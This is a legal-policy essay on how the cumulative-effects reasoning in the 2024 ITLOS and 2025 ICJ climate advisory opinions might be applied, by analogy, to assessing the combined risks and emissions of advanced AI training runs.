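# Assessing the cumulative effects of AI training runs: the 2024 ITLOS and 2025 ICJ climate opinions as a model

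## Impact assessment, cumulative harm and the two climate opinions

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of the likely effects of a planned activity, such as a dam, a mine or a motorway. Most countries require a developer or public authority to complete one before a large project can go ahead. An EIA normally covers one project at a time, which works badly when the harm comes from thousands of projects together, as it does with climate change. In such cases, assessors use the term "cumulative effect" for the effect of an activity combined with those of other past, present and foreseeable activities.

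In a 2024 opinion on greenhouse gases, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) said that the assessment of a planned activity can include its cumulative effects. In 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), also dealing with greenhouse gases, said that states must assess those effects. The same reasoning could govern the training of advanced AI models, where part of the danger may also come from the combined actions of many developers. This is a proposal by analogy rather than existing law, since no court or treaty has applied the two opinions to AI.

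### How an assessment proceeds

Countries divide the work differently, but an EIA usually has six steps. The first is screening, in which an official decides whether the project needs an assessment, often using a list of project types or a size limit. Nearly every such list includes coal-fired power stations. The second is scoping, which settles which effects the study must cover, over what area and for how many years, and which alternatives it must compare. The third is prediction, the technical core. For a power station, engineers and ecologists estimate the state of the air, the river and the neighbours' health with and without the station, and count the difference as its effect. The state they compare the project against is called the baseline.

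Somebody must next judge whether the predicted effects are significant, because legal duties tend to begin only where harm is significant. The authority then refuses the permit, grants it, or grants it on conditions, such as a filter on the chimney. Monitoring follows once the station is running, to check whether the predictions were right and whether the operator keeps to the conditions.

This method works well enough for the river and the neighbours, since one station may do most of the damage to both, but it fails for carbon dioxide. Suppose the station will emit 5 million tonnes of it a year. The world emits a little under 40 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, so the station's share is roughly one part in 8,000, and no instrument could detect its effect on global temperature. An assessor who studies this station alone will write that its effect on the climate is not significant.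 The assessors of later stations will write the same, even though their arithmetic is correct. A numerical threshold does not solve the problem. If "significant" meant one per cent of world emissions, a single application would have to include about 80 such stations to reach it.

Each assessor measures an increment, and nobody assesses the total. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the ICJ similarly traced the risk to the sum of all emitting activities over time, not to any one of them. A cumulative assessment therefore covers the station together with those already running and those that others are planning.

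### Who asked the two courts

ITLOS is the court created by the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty on the use and protection of the oceans. The request for its climate opinion came from the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law, which was founded in October 2021 and can seek opinions from ITLOS under its founding agreement. When it filed the request on 12 December 2022, its six members were Antigua and Barbuda, Tuvalu, Palau, Niue, Vanuatu and Saint Lucia. The Commission asked what the parties to the Convention must do to prevent greenhouse gases from polluting the sea and to protect the sea from climate change. Twenty-one judges answered unanimously on 21 May 2024 (ITLOS, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*, 2024).

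Some participants objected that most parties to the Convention never agreed to the island states' arrangement. ITLOS replied in *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024) that the consent of other states was irrelevant because an advisory opinion is not binding and goes to the body that requested it.

The ICJ is the principal court of the United Nations, with fifteen judges, and the request for its opinion had much wider backing. The request grew out of a campaign by young people in the Pacific, which the government of Vanuatu took up. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 29 March 2023, with 132 states as co-sponsors. The Assembly asked what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow for states that have caused significant harm to it. States and organisations submitted 91 written statements,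 more than in any earlier advisory case, and 96 states and 11 organisations spoke at the hearings in December 2024, according to *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), a briefing from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The Court answered on 23 July 2025, also unanimously.

### What an advisory opinion is worth

An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from a body with the authority to ask one. It does not settle a dispute or order anyone to do anything. According to the ICJ's introductory leaflet *The Court at a glance*, it is usually up to the UN bodies that request an opinion to decide whether and how to give effect to it.

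Lawyers nevertheless treat such opinions as much more than advice, and a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives shows why. In 2019 the ICJ had advised that Britain's continued administration of the Chagos Archipelago, which Mauritius claims, was unlawful. The Maldives argued that this opinion bound no state and could not have settled who owned the islands. In *Delimitation Mauritius/Maldives* (2021), a special chamber of ITLOS accepted that the opinion was not binding, but held that legal findings in an ICJ opinion carry "no less weight and authority than those in judgments", because the UN's principal court reaches them with the same rigour. It also found that the 2019 opinion had "unmistakable implications" for Britain's claim.

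That reasoning concerned the ICJ, and part of it rests on the ICJ's special place in the United Nations, which ITLOS does not share. Brown (2025), an ITLOS judge who sat in the 2024 climate case, extends the point to advisory opinions in general. The extension is plausible, though Brown belongs to a court that benefits from it.

An advisory opinion does not bind states, but both courts claim only to explain existing law, which does bind them. The ICJ repeated in 2025 that it "states the existing law and does not legislate", so a government that wants to ignore an opinion has to argue that the judges got the law wrong.

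The Swiss government holds that ICJ opinions are not legally binding but do reflect the current state of international law, which seems to be the majority view. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the climate opinion as an authoritative contribution to clarifying existing law. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) gives the vote as 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States voted against the resolution, objecting that it "improperly treats the Court's opinion as irrefutably authoritative" when states disagree about the Court's conclusions. This objection is especially important for AI because American companies carry out many of the largest training runs.

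### The duty behind the opinions

Much of what the ICJ said about climate harm rests on customary international law, which binds all states because states generally follow its rules and accept them as law. A state cannot escape such a rule by declining to sign a treaty. One of these rules requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment. It goes back to a 1941 arbitration over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States.

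This rule sets a standard of due diligence. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm, and a court judges the state's conduct, not the outcome. The care required varies by case, rising with the probability and seriousness of the harm and with the state's capabilities.

Carrying out an EIA is part of that care. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the ICJ held that a state has not exercised due diligence if it fails to assess a project that may do significant harm across a border. The Court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law, and both climate opinions repeat that passage. This leaves governments considerable discretion. It also means that governments, not companies, owe the duty directly, and they have to fulfil it by regulating what companies do.

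### Training runs and the risks they share

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips process a large body of text, images or practice tasks and adjust the model's internal numbers so that its outputs come closer to what the developer wants. Engineers measure the size of a run in arithmetic operations, and some laws use that count to decide which models attract extra duties.

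Developers commonly test a new model for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Because these tests concern one model, they may miss how the training run affects other developers' behaviour, and they do not add its risk to that of other developers' runs.

Racing occurs when developers speed up or cut precautions in response to one another's progress. A run whose model passes every test can still lead a rival to launch earlier and drop a month of safety work. Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from the first developer to others, including through models that anyone can download. Even a developer that keeps a dangerous capability behind good safeguards can show competitors, by building it, that it is achievable.

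Aggregate risk is the total risk from all developers' activities. If each of five runs has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. A regulator that would accept each run on its own might well reject the combined risk.

In an invented case, one of five similar developers plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations (the example run), and the other four plan comparable runs within a year. If one chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, the example run would occupy about 58,000 chips for a hundred days. A project of that size needs planning, so there is time to study it beforehand, as there is with a power station.

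An assessor who looked only at the example run might report that the developer's safeguards are sound and that the new model will be much like those of its competitors. The assessors of the other four runs could report the same, and nobody would have assessed the five together. Someone would first have to establish whether any state has a duty to require a combined assessment, and which runs are large enough to need one. The assessor would then have to describe the world without this run, estimate what the run adds to racing and to the spread of capabilities, and judge whether its share of the total is significant, after which a government would have to decide how to respond.

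## What the two opinions say about cumulative effects

Both courts broadly said that a state has to consider polluting activities in combination, but some sentences state the duty more strongly than others. A lawyer advising a ministry would want to know where the judges wrote "must" and where "may", and whether they meant every project that emits greenhouse gases or only the large ones. ITLOS covered the subject in paragraphs 352 to 367 of its opinion, and the ICJ in paragraphs 274 to 279 and 293 to 299.

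### ITLOS: a permission and a duty

ITLOS had to interpret article 206 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The article applies when a state has "reasonable grounds for believing" that planned activities under its jurisdiction or control may cause substantial pollution of the sea, or significant and harmful changes to it. The state must then assess the potential effects "as far as practicable" and report the results.

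ITLOS read the conditions for this duty broadly. The word "planned" means that the assessment must come before the project starts, and the duty covers both private and government projects, at sea or on land. The phrase "reasonable grounds" gives a state some discretion, but the Tribunal kept it narrow. The state must use facts and scientific knowledge to judge whether an activity may cause this kind of harm, and potential harm counts as well as actual harm. The precautionary approach, which means acting against a serious threat before the science is certain, may narrow the discretion further. A state therefore cannot escape the duty just by declaring that it sees no cause for concern.

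States have more freedom over what an assessment contains, because the Tribunal followed the ICJ's 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* on that point. But under that judgment, a state must still take into account the size and nature of the development, the harm it is likely to do, and the need for due diligence in carrying out the assessment.

In paragraph 365, the Tribunal cautiously agreed with some participants that an assessment may cover cumulative effects. It wrote that the broad wording of article 206 "does not preclude" an assessment from including the combined impacts of the planned activity and other activities. It reasoned that a planned activity may be insignificant in isolation but still produce significant effects in interaction with others, which applies directly to greenhouse gases. The Tribunal also used "does not preclude" for social and economic impacts. This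 wording permits a state to include cumulative impacts in its assessment but does not require it to.

Two paragraphs later, the Tribunal used much stronger language in its conclusion. Under paragraph 367, any planned activity that may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes through greenhouse gas emissions, "including cumulative effects, shall be subjected to an environmental impact assessment".

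Part of the difference arises because paragraph 365 deals with the content of an assessment and paragraph 367 with the activities that need one. But paragraph 367 can still be read in two ways. On the wide reading, "including cumulative effects" describes the harm that triggers the duty, so an activity needs an assessment if it may cause substantial pollution together with others. The coal-fired station that emits one part in 8,000 of the world's fossil carbon dioxide would then need one, and so would a single delivery lorry, because its exhaust adds to the same total. On the narrow reading, the activity must be capable of substantial pollution through its own emissions, and the phrase is a reminder to consider combined effects during the assessment.

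The Tribunal did not choose between the two readings. The wide reading fits the sentence better, since the phrase is among the conditions for an assessment. It also fits paragraph 362, where the Tribunal said that the exact threshold has "little relevance" for greenhouse gases, given their effect on the sea. But the wide reading would be unworkable without some cut-off, and the Tribunal did not provide one. It noted that the high seas biodiversity treaty has detailed rules on assessment thresholds, but did not say that they should apply here. No state could practicably assess every lorry, so the words "as far as practicable" may have to serve as the cut-off.

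### The ICJ on harm from many sources

The ICJ approached the problem through customary law. The duty to prevent harm begins when there is a risk of significant harm to the environment (paras. 274–275). A state must judge that risk by its probability and severity together, and take into account risks that today's activities may pose in the distant future.

Paragraph 276 applies this test to harm with many causes. A risk of significant harm may exist where the damage comes from "the cumulative effect of different acts" by various states and private actors, even if it is hard to tell which state is responsible for which share. The key sentence comes next in the United Nations text of the opinion: "States must assess the possible cumulative effects of their acts". This duty extends to planned activities under their jurisdiction or control, including those of private companies.

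In support, the ICJ quoted the ITLOS passage about activities that look insignificant in isolation, but left out the words "does not preclude" just before it. ITLOS had permitted cumulative assessment under the Convention in 2024, but the ICJ treated it as a requirement of customary law in 2025 and gave little explanation for the change.

The sentence leaves some doubt about whether a state must count the effects of activities outside its own territory. The context suggests that it must, since the previous sentence concerns the acts of various states and the quoted ITLOS passage refers to "other activities" without any national limit. The sentence obliges states to assess cumulative effects but does not mention EIAs. The ICJ discussed the form of the assessment only in paragraph 298.

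In paragraph 277, the ICJ explained why climate change is unlike the smelter fumes in the 1941 Trail Smelter arbitration. Every state contributes to climate change, though very unequally, and the danger comes from their combined contributions. The court said that conduct that is "environmentally insignificant in isolation" can still give rise to the duty of prevention. Its wording was that the cumulative nature of the risk does not mean that individual conduct cannot engage the duty, so a small source may engage it but does not necessarily do so. The court added that averting the danger takes "a co-ordinated and co-operative response" from states.

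Relying on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, the ICJ found in paragraph 278 that accumulated emissions are already causing significant harm, so the climate has crossed the threshold. Whether a specific harm to a specific state is an effect of climate change must be decided case by case. In paragraph 279, the court rejected the objection that the causes are too diffuse for the duty to apply. The duty arises from the general risk, to which states contribute "in markedly different ways".

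A finding that the coal-fired station's own effect on the climate is insignificant may be correct, but it no longer ends the inquiry. The ICJ tested the significance of the total effect, and the total effect meets that test. The remaining question is how much care the state owes over the station's contribution.

### Precaution and the rule behind EIAs

The ICJ's treatment of uncertainty matters here because predictions about combined effects are usually less certain than predictions about a single source. In paragraph 293, the court wrote that states should not use incomplete science as a reason to delay preventive action. It cited Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In paragraph 294, it adopted a sentence from a 2011 ITLOS opinion on seabed mining, which said that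 a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards risks of which there are "plausible indications". That is a low threshold for starting to investigate, but what a state must do afterwards is much less clear, since the ICJ described precaution as a guide to the standard of care, "where applicable".

In paragraphs 295 to 297, the ICJ classed assessment as a procedural step, distinct from substantive measures such as limits on emissions. It again started from *Pulp Mills*, where it had said that an EIA "may now be considered a requirement under general international law". In 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the ICJ extended the principle from industrial projects to all proposed activities that may do significant harm across a border.

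The ICJ opinion goes further. In paragraph 297, the Court treated the EIA requirement as one instance of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". If so, a project-by-project EIA is one way to follow the general rule, and a state may use others where they work better. The Court added in the same paragraph that an assessment has to take account of the specific character of the risk. A study designed for local smoke would not do that for carbon dioxide. However, the general rule concerns risks to the environment, and the Court did not consider whether states must assess other kinds of risk.

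### Paragraph 298: general procedures and individual EIAs

Paragraph 298 is the most useful for designing a system of cumulative assessment. It opens with the *Pulp Mills* passage on the content of an EIA. The judges then observed that the risks of climate change have features that may make some forms of assessment less appropriate. They concluded that it "may therefore be reasonable" to assess the risk from emissions "by way of general procedures covering different forms of activities".

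A general procedure assesses many kinds of activity together instead of one project at a time. This suits cumulative harm because somebody adds up the contributions once, whereas thousands of separate assessors would each report a negligible figure. But the ICJ said only that this approach may be reasonable, and it gave no example. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the passage "open to interpretation" and suggests that the ICJ may have meant either a national decision to reopen bidding for oil and gas exploration or a strategic assessment, which a government carries out before taking decisions on a broad range of activities. The second seems closer to the text, because a bidding round for oil and gas hardly covers "different forms of activities".

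The ICJ's next sentence limits this permission. General procedures "do not exclude that possible specific climate-related effects must be assessed" in the EIAs of individual projects, for instance to examine "their possible downstream effects". A downstream effect arises when others use what the assessed activity produces. For an oil well, this is mainly the carbon dioxide released when drivers and airlines burn the oil. Because "must" follows "do not exclude that", the sentence only leaves open the possibility of a duty. A state with a general procedure may still have to study the individual project, but the ICJ did not say when.

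Jones (2026), in *What Does the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, quotes the sentence from paragraph 298 without its first half and concludes that the ICJ has ruled that EIAs for fossil fuel projects must include emissions from burning the fuel. The sentence alone does not support that conclusion, but Jones has other support for it. Elsewhere in the opinion, the ICJ counted the production of fossil fuels, and not only their consumption, as conduct that the law covers. In a joint declaration, two of the fifteen judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, wrote that fossil fuels "are produced in order to be burned" and that a state assessing environmental risk therefore has to account for the resulting emissions. The conclusion is probably right for oil wells and coal mines, but it rests more on this context than on the wording of paragraph 298.

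The ICJ then acknowledged that the "cumulative and diffuse nature" of emissions makes risk assessment difficult, but it still "considers it important" that all states provide for and conduct EIAs of "particularly significant proposed individual activities", using the best available science. "Important" is weaker than the "must" of paragraph 276. Yet the ICJ addressed all states and called for both legislation and assessments, so a government with no means of assessing the emissions of an enormous coal mine would struggle to show due diligence. The ICJ did not explain what makes an activity particularly significant. The criterion could be the tonnes emitted, the share of national emissions or how many years of emissions the project would lock in.

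The paragraph ends with a reason to assess individual projects. Such assessments could uncover "previously unknown information" about ways to reduce a project's emissions. The assessor of the coal-fired station therefore only has to find out whether a more efficient turbine, another fuel or a smaller plant would emit less. That information is useful however small the station's share of emissions, and the assessor does not have to show that 5 million tonnes a year will alter the global temperature.

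Paragraphs 276 and 298 are best read as a two-level system, although the ICJ did not describe them that way. The duty to assess cumulative effects applies generally, and a general procedure can fulfil it for ordinary activities. The largest projects also need their own EIA. A country that relied only on project studies that each ignored the others would not meet paragraph 276. If it had only a general procedure and never examined its largest projects individually, it would fall short of what the ICJ called important in paragraph 298.

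### Telling other states

Under paragraph 299, a state planning an activity that creates a risk of significant harm "sometimes" has to notify other states and consult them in good faith. In *Pulp Mills* it was clear whom to consult, since Argentina lay across the river, but carbon dioxide emissions don't affect just one neighbouring state. The ICJ wrote that consultation is "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate, and gave the example of a change of policy on resources linked to emissions. It said the same of cases involving information that states need in order to co-operate.

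In *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation*, a 2026 post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, law student Advitiya Pathak argues that this turns an obligation between neighbours into one owed to all states. On that view, a licensing round or a subsidy scheme can trigger the duty just as a single mine can. Pathak also reports a narrower interpretation by the legal scholar Voigt, who sees consultation as one element of due diligence when a state plans fossil fuel projects that may affect the energy transition elsewhere. The ICJ's cautious wording favours Voigt, since "sometimes" is weak support for a duty owed to all states. But the ICJ's own example was a policy, not a project, which favours Pathak's view that policies can also trigger the duty.

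### What the courts left open

Neither court required an EIA for every project that emits greenhouse gases. Paragraph 298 of the ICJ opinion singles out particularly significant activities and lets states handle the rest by general procedures. Baker (2025), in *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a message from the head of the International Association for Impact Assessment, quotes most of that paragraph but then tells members that states must conduct EIAs before "any activities that could generate GHG". Baker also passes on an AI system's summary that calls EIAs "non-negotiable". Both statements are broader than the paragraph.

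Neither opinion gives a numerical threshold for significance or a method for adding effects together. On significance, the ICJ said only that the existence of a risk of significant harm "should be determined objectively" (paragraph 300). Neither opinion specifies how many years of past emissions to include, which planned projects are certain enough to count, or how to divide a combined effect among those who cause it. The ICJ seems to have expected governments to work some of this out jointly, since it said that states must co-operate to achieve concrete reduction targets or "a methodology for determining contributions of individual States" (paragraph 305). These would concern countries' shares and still leave each country to deal with individual projects.

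The passages on assessment also do not forbid a project because of what its environmental impact assessment finds. The duty to assess is procedural, so a government can assess a project thoroughly and still approve it. But if the assessment finds a serious harm, approval carries some legal risk, because the government still owes due diligence to prevent that harm and its own report would be evidence of what it knew. ITLOS made a related point when it called compliance with the procedural duties "a relevant factor" in meeting the general obligation to protect the sea.

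### How lawyers and judges read the passages

Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, doubts that the ICJ has told states much about what they must do. Mayer accepts that the duty of prevention binds every state but finds its content unclear, because the ICJ demanded a "stringent" and objective standard of diligence without a clear method for determining whether a state has met it. Mayer is also careful about EIAs, writing that the ICJ "suggests" that prevention "may imply" a requirement to carry them out.

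To make the duty usable, Mayer proposes that courts look for signs of diligence: a long-term strategy, medium-term targets, policies consistent with those targets and a working EIA requirement. One missing assessment would prove little by itself, but if a state repeatedly failed to take such steps, a court could presume that it was not exercising diligence, and the state could try to rebut the presumption. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in 2024, when it relied on "critical lacunae" in Swiss climate policy as a whole in finding against Switzerland.

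Mayer finds support in Judge Nolte's declaration, which rejects deriving fixed emission limits for a state from customary law alone, because courts would then have to make climate policy. Judge Xue stressed how much national circumstances differ, especially between rich and poor countries. Bhandari and Cleveland replied in effect that such differences do not excuse any state from taking necessary measures within its means.

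Jutta Brunnée, an international lawyer at the University of Toronto, reads the opinion more favourably in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). Earlier ICJ judgments had seemed to suggest that a state that skipped an assessment broke the duty of prevention only if harm followed. Brunnée thinks the ICJ has now removed this apparent requirement, because it said that a failure to take appropriate action may be wrongful whether or not it causes harm. A state's failure to assess climate risks from activities under its jurisdiction could then by itself violate the duty of prevention. For the same reason, Brunnée thinks a government can no longer avoid its own duty with the "drop in the ocean" defence that others contribute too.

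The ICJ held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole, so any state may invoke another's breach, even if it has not been injured. Brunnée reasons that this also applies to the procedural duties. If that is right, a small island state could complain about another state's failure to carry out an assessment, even on the other side of the world, provided that some court had jurisdiction.

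Mayer would treat a missing EIA as evidence of a breach, while for Brunnée it could be the breach. Foster gives a reason to prefer Brunnée's view, which is that custom requires EIAs independently as well as through due diligence. The ICJ also repeated from *Pulp Mills* that states may have to answer separately for their procedural and substantive duties. But this only helps a complainant who can show that an EIA was required, and paragraph 298 makes that hard for all but the largest projects. A state that licensed a giant oil field without studying its emissions would be open to a claim on either view. A state that handled ten thousand boilers through a general procedure would be hard to fault. Mayer's doubts are justified for everything between these two cases.

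Several judges were uneasy about the generality of the whole opinion. Papadaki (2026, *In a general manner*) notes that Tomka and Nolte both compared it to the oracle at Delphi. Tomka was criticizing a passage on sinking islands and statehood, while Nolte had a broader concern about how future litigants might interpret the text. Papadaki regards the generality as partly an advantage because later courts can develop the law case by case, though that is more useful to scholars than to an official who has to write an assessment guideline now.

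### The Inter-American opinion

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued its own climate opinion in July 2025. For climate impact assessment, the opinion adds attention to the people affected. According to Pathak's summary, the court confirmed that the American Convention on Human Rights entitles people to take part in climate decisions, obtain meaningful information about climate risks and seek effective remedies from judges. Applied to an EIA, these rights would let residents read the study, comment on it before the decision and challenge it in court.

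The Inter-American judges also recognised the prevention of environmental harm as *jus cogens*, the small class of rules that states cannot set aside even by agreement. The ICJ left that question open. The American Convention binds only its parties, and the United States has never ratified it. All three courts relied on the IPCC and called for "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts in emissions, according to a textbook supplement from IGSD (2026). A fourth request, to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, was still pending in August 2026.

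### Use of the EIA passages up to 2026

The passages on assessment have had their clearest effect in litigation over three Norwegian oil fields. In late 2025 the European Court of Human Rights considered the ICJ's opinion at length and held that an EIA for oil and gas production must at least quantify the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel abroad. Jones reports that Norway's Borgarting Court of Appeal reached the same conclusion on combustion emissions in 2026 and referred to the ICJ's opinion. How much the ICJ contributed is uncertain, because the court of the European Free Trade Association had required such estimates for the same fields before the ICJ gave its opinion.

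ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law charity, has published notes to help lawyers use the ICJ's conclusions in pending and future cases. The International Law Commission, a UN body of experts that codifies international law, has drawn on both climate opinions in its new work on due diligence. Its rapporteur credits them with clarifying the factors that show whether a state has been diligent, though Papadaki finds that the rapporteur's report does not yet identify those factors clearly. Lang and Koecke are more sceptical about the ICJ opinion's importance. They think that presenting it as a great victory for climate justice may help campaigners but overstates what an advisory opinion can do.

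The two rulings on Norwegian oil concern a project's downstream effects. As Jones describes them, neither required an authority to add one project's effects to those of other projects. The ICJ's "must assess" in paragraph 276 is about these combined effects. Jones recommends that governments consider a project's end-use emissions together with those of existing and planned projects around the world.

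## Whether the reasoning carries over from emissions to AI training

Both opinions concern greenhouse gases. To apply their reasoning to the dangers of advanced AI, a lawyer would have to show that states have a duty to prevent this kind of harm, and that the duty covers harm that many actors cause together. The lawyer would also have to show that states cannot fulfil the duty without assessing combined effects beforehand, and that training runs create a real risk of such harm.

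The point about many actors carries over most easily. The ICJ stated it for environmental harm in general, and its logic applies to five AI developers as much as to thousands of power stations. The other points are harder to carry over, especially the duty of prevention, because it is unclear whether states have any such duty when the harm is not environmental.

### Emissions from training

The ICJ opinion applies directly to the climate harm caused by AI training's greenhouse gas emissions, without any analogy. The court defined the relevant conduct as everything states do, or fail to do, that leads to climate damage through such emissions, even if the conduct itself emits nothing (paragraphs 94–95 of the United Nations text). It included private companies within a state's jurisdiction or effective control. Training a model uses a great deal of electricity, so a government's decision to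 let a developer build a gas-powered data centre for it falls within that definition.

The example run would emit roughly 78,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide if its electricity came from gas. This estimate assumes that each of the 58,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so the run needs about 81 megawatts for a hundred days, or 195,000 megawatt-hours. It also assumes that gas generation emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The coal-fired station that emits 5 million tonnes a year would emit 78,000 tonnes in under six days.

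The ICJ called for individual environmental impact assessments of "particularly significant" activities. A single training run would hardly qualify, but a large data centre might. A site that drew a gigawatt of gas-fired power all year would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year, close to the coal station's emissions. For emissions, it therefore makes sense to assess the data centre over its lifetime, including the electricity it uses to run finished models for customers.

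Racing and misuse are different because they need not involve pollution. A rival that drops a month of safety tests doesn't pollute anything, and neither does a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. It would be a stretch to treat every threat to health as an environmental one. The ICJ has long described the environment broadly, as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health" of human beings, and a lawyer might argue that a pandemic started with a model's help would damage all three, but the court used that phrase to explain why the environment matters to people. The argument works better for environmental damage in the ordinary sense, for instance if an attacker used a model to make a chemical plant leak into a shared river, though such damage is a small part of what worries people about advanced AI.

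### The duty not to let territory be used for harm

The environmental rule is based on a broader one that is not specific to the environment. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The Court referred to every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

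The ICJ cited *Corfu Channel* in 2025 when it traced the origins of the duty to prevent environmental harm (paragraph 272), and it took its definition of due diligence from a 2007 judgment about preventing genocide (paragraph 135). So neither the origin of the duty nor the standard of care is specific to pollution. The ICJ also rejected some participants' argument that the environmental duty covered only direct harm from one country to another. An advocate can therefore argue that the same general rule supports a duty for AI.

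This argument is respectable, but it requires a larger inferential step than the ICJ took. As Mayer explains, the Court deduced the climate duty from an existing one. States must prevent significant harm to the environment, and the climate system is part of the environment, so states must prevent significant harm to the climate system. No comparable duty is established for AI. A court would have to build one from *Corfu Channel*, without the declarations, treaties and decades of practice that support the environmental rule. The genocide judgment doesn't supply one either, because the duty to prevent genocide came from a treaty, and the ICJ borrowed only the measure of how hard a state must try.

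The wording of the 1949 rule also fits AI training badly. Albania knew of specific mines in one channel, whereas a government that allows the example run knows that a developer is training a model, and perhaps that such models carry risks, but does not know of any act against another state. It is unclear, too, whose territory counts. If someone in another country uses the finished model to attack a third, the attack did not come from the country where the developer trained the model.

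Tran (2026) describes a much simpler case in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a study of liability for AI harm across borders. A company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model, and the chatbot gives out false health information. The company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is still unsettled.

The ICJ counted fuel production as relevant conduct, even though oil producers, like AI developers, can object that other people cause the harm by using the product. The link between production and harm is weaker for AI, because oil is produced to be burned, while most people who use an AI model do not attack anyone with it.

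### Due diligence in cyber operations

The environmental standard has so far not spread to the law on cyber operations, which is the closest test of whether it will extend to digital technology. Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, examines the question in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026). The main reference work is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. They accepted a duty of due diligence, but a much weaker one than for the environment. It applies only when a state knows of the harmful operation and the harm passes a high threshold, and it does not require the state to prevent harm or even to monitor its networks.

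If that version of due diligence governed AI, it would provide no basis for cumulative assessment, because states could hardly be required to add up risks they have no duty to look for.

Jensen expects some governments and campaigners to borrow the ICJ's language for cyber operations, and mostly dislikes the prospect. If the same duties applied there, governments would have to watch private networks far more closely, which raises human rights concerns. They would also have to notify possible victims in advance, which would affect much cyber espionage and would probably have ruled out Stuxnet, the malware planted in Iran's nuclear facilities. Jensen sees no current cause for alarm, because the ICJ limited its opinion to the environment, but thinks the opinion opens the way to applying its reasoning more widely.

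The objection about monitoring seems much weaker for training runs. A government may have to inspect private traffic to find attacks on a network, but it can find out about 58,000 chips running for a hundred days by asking the developer and checking with the electricity supplier. In this respect a training run is more like a power station than a cyber operation, although its harms are more like those of cyber operations because they come about through software and what other people do with it.

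Jensen also notes that private companies and individuals carry out most cyber activity, and that many states have largely left them alone. The ICJ, following ITLOS, drew the opposite conclusion for the climate, that due diligence is especially relevant where private actors carry out most of the activity (paragraph 252). Private companies also train most of the largest AI models, so this point helps those who argue that the reasoning carries over to AI training.

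A customary rule requires state practice, which is lacking for AI training. Jensen and Sean Watts found no consensus on how due diligence applies to cyber operations, even though governments have debated the question for years. There is even less state practice on AI. Some governments impose safety duties on the developers of large models, but none appears to have said that customary law obliges it to assess the combined risk of training runs. A court could not make up for this by declaring such a rule desirable, since its task is to state existing law.

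### The right to life

Human rights law protects people's lives whatever the threat, so it applies whether or not the harm is environmental. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI to guard against the risk of human extinction.

The argument starts from article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, which forbids states to take life arbitrarily. That prohibition alone does little about AI, since private companies develop most of it and human rights law does not bind them directly. The argument therefore depends on a state's positive obligation to protect people from threats that others create. The UN Human Rights Committee, interpreting article 6 in General Comment 36 (2019), said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and can breach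 the obligation even if nobody dies. The threat need not come from a person, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar obligation to a natural disaster.

Uncertainty is the main obstacle to applying the reasoning to AI training. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to particular people's lives. Nobody could show that a future AI catastrophe meets this test.

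Druzin and colleagues reply that courts apply a looser test to dangerous activities. The European Court has required states to protect people living near a waste site or a reservoir from harm that had not yet happened. The Human Rights Committee has considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. Druzin and colleagues infer from such cases a general obligation to take precautions against grave but uncertain threats to life.

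The inference is reasonable, but it goes further than the cases do. General Comment 36 endorses precaution in the context of environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The waste sites and reservoirs in those cases are familiar hazards, and engineers know how they fail. Extinction is also about the hardest AI risk to prove, so a case based on a lesser danger would be easier to make. If tests showed that a model could help someone produce a known pathogen, a government would find it hard to argue that the threat was unforeseeable.

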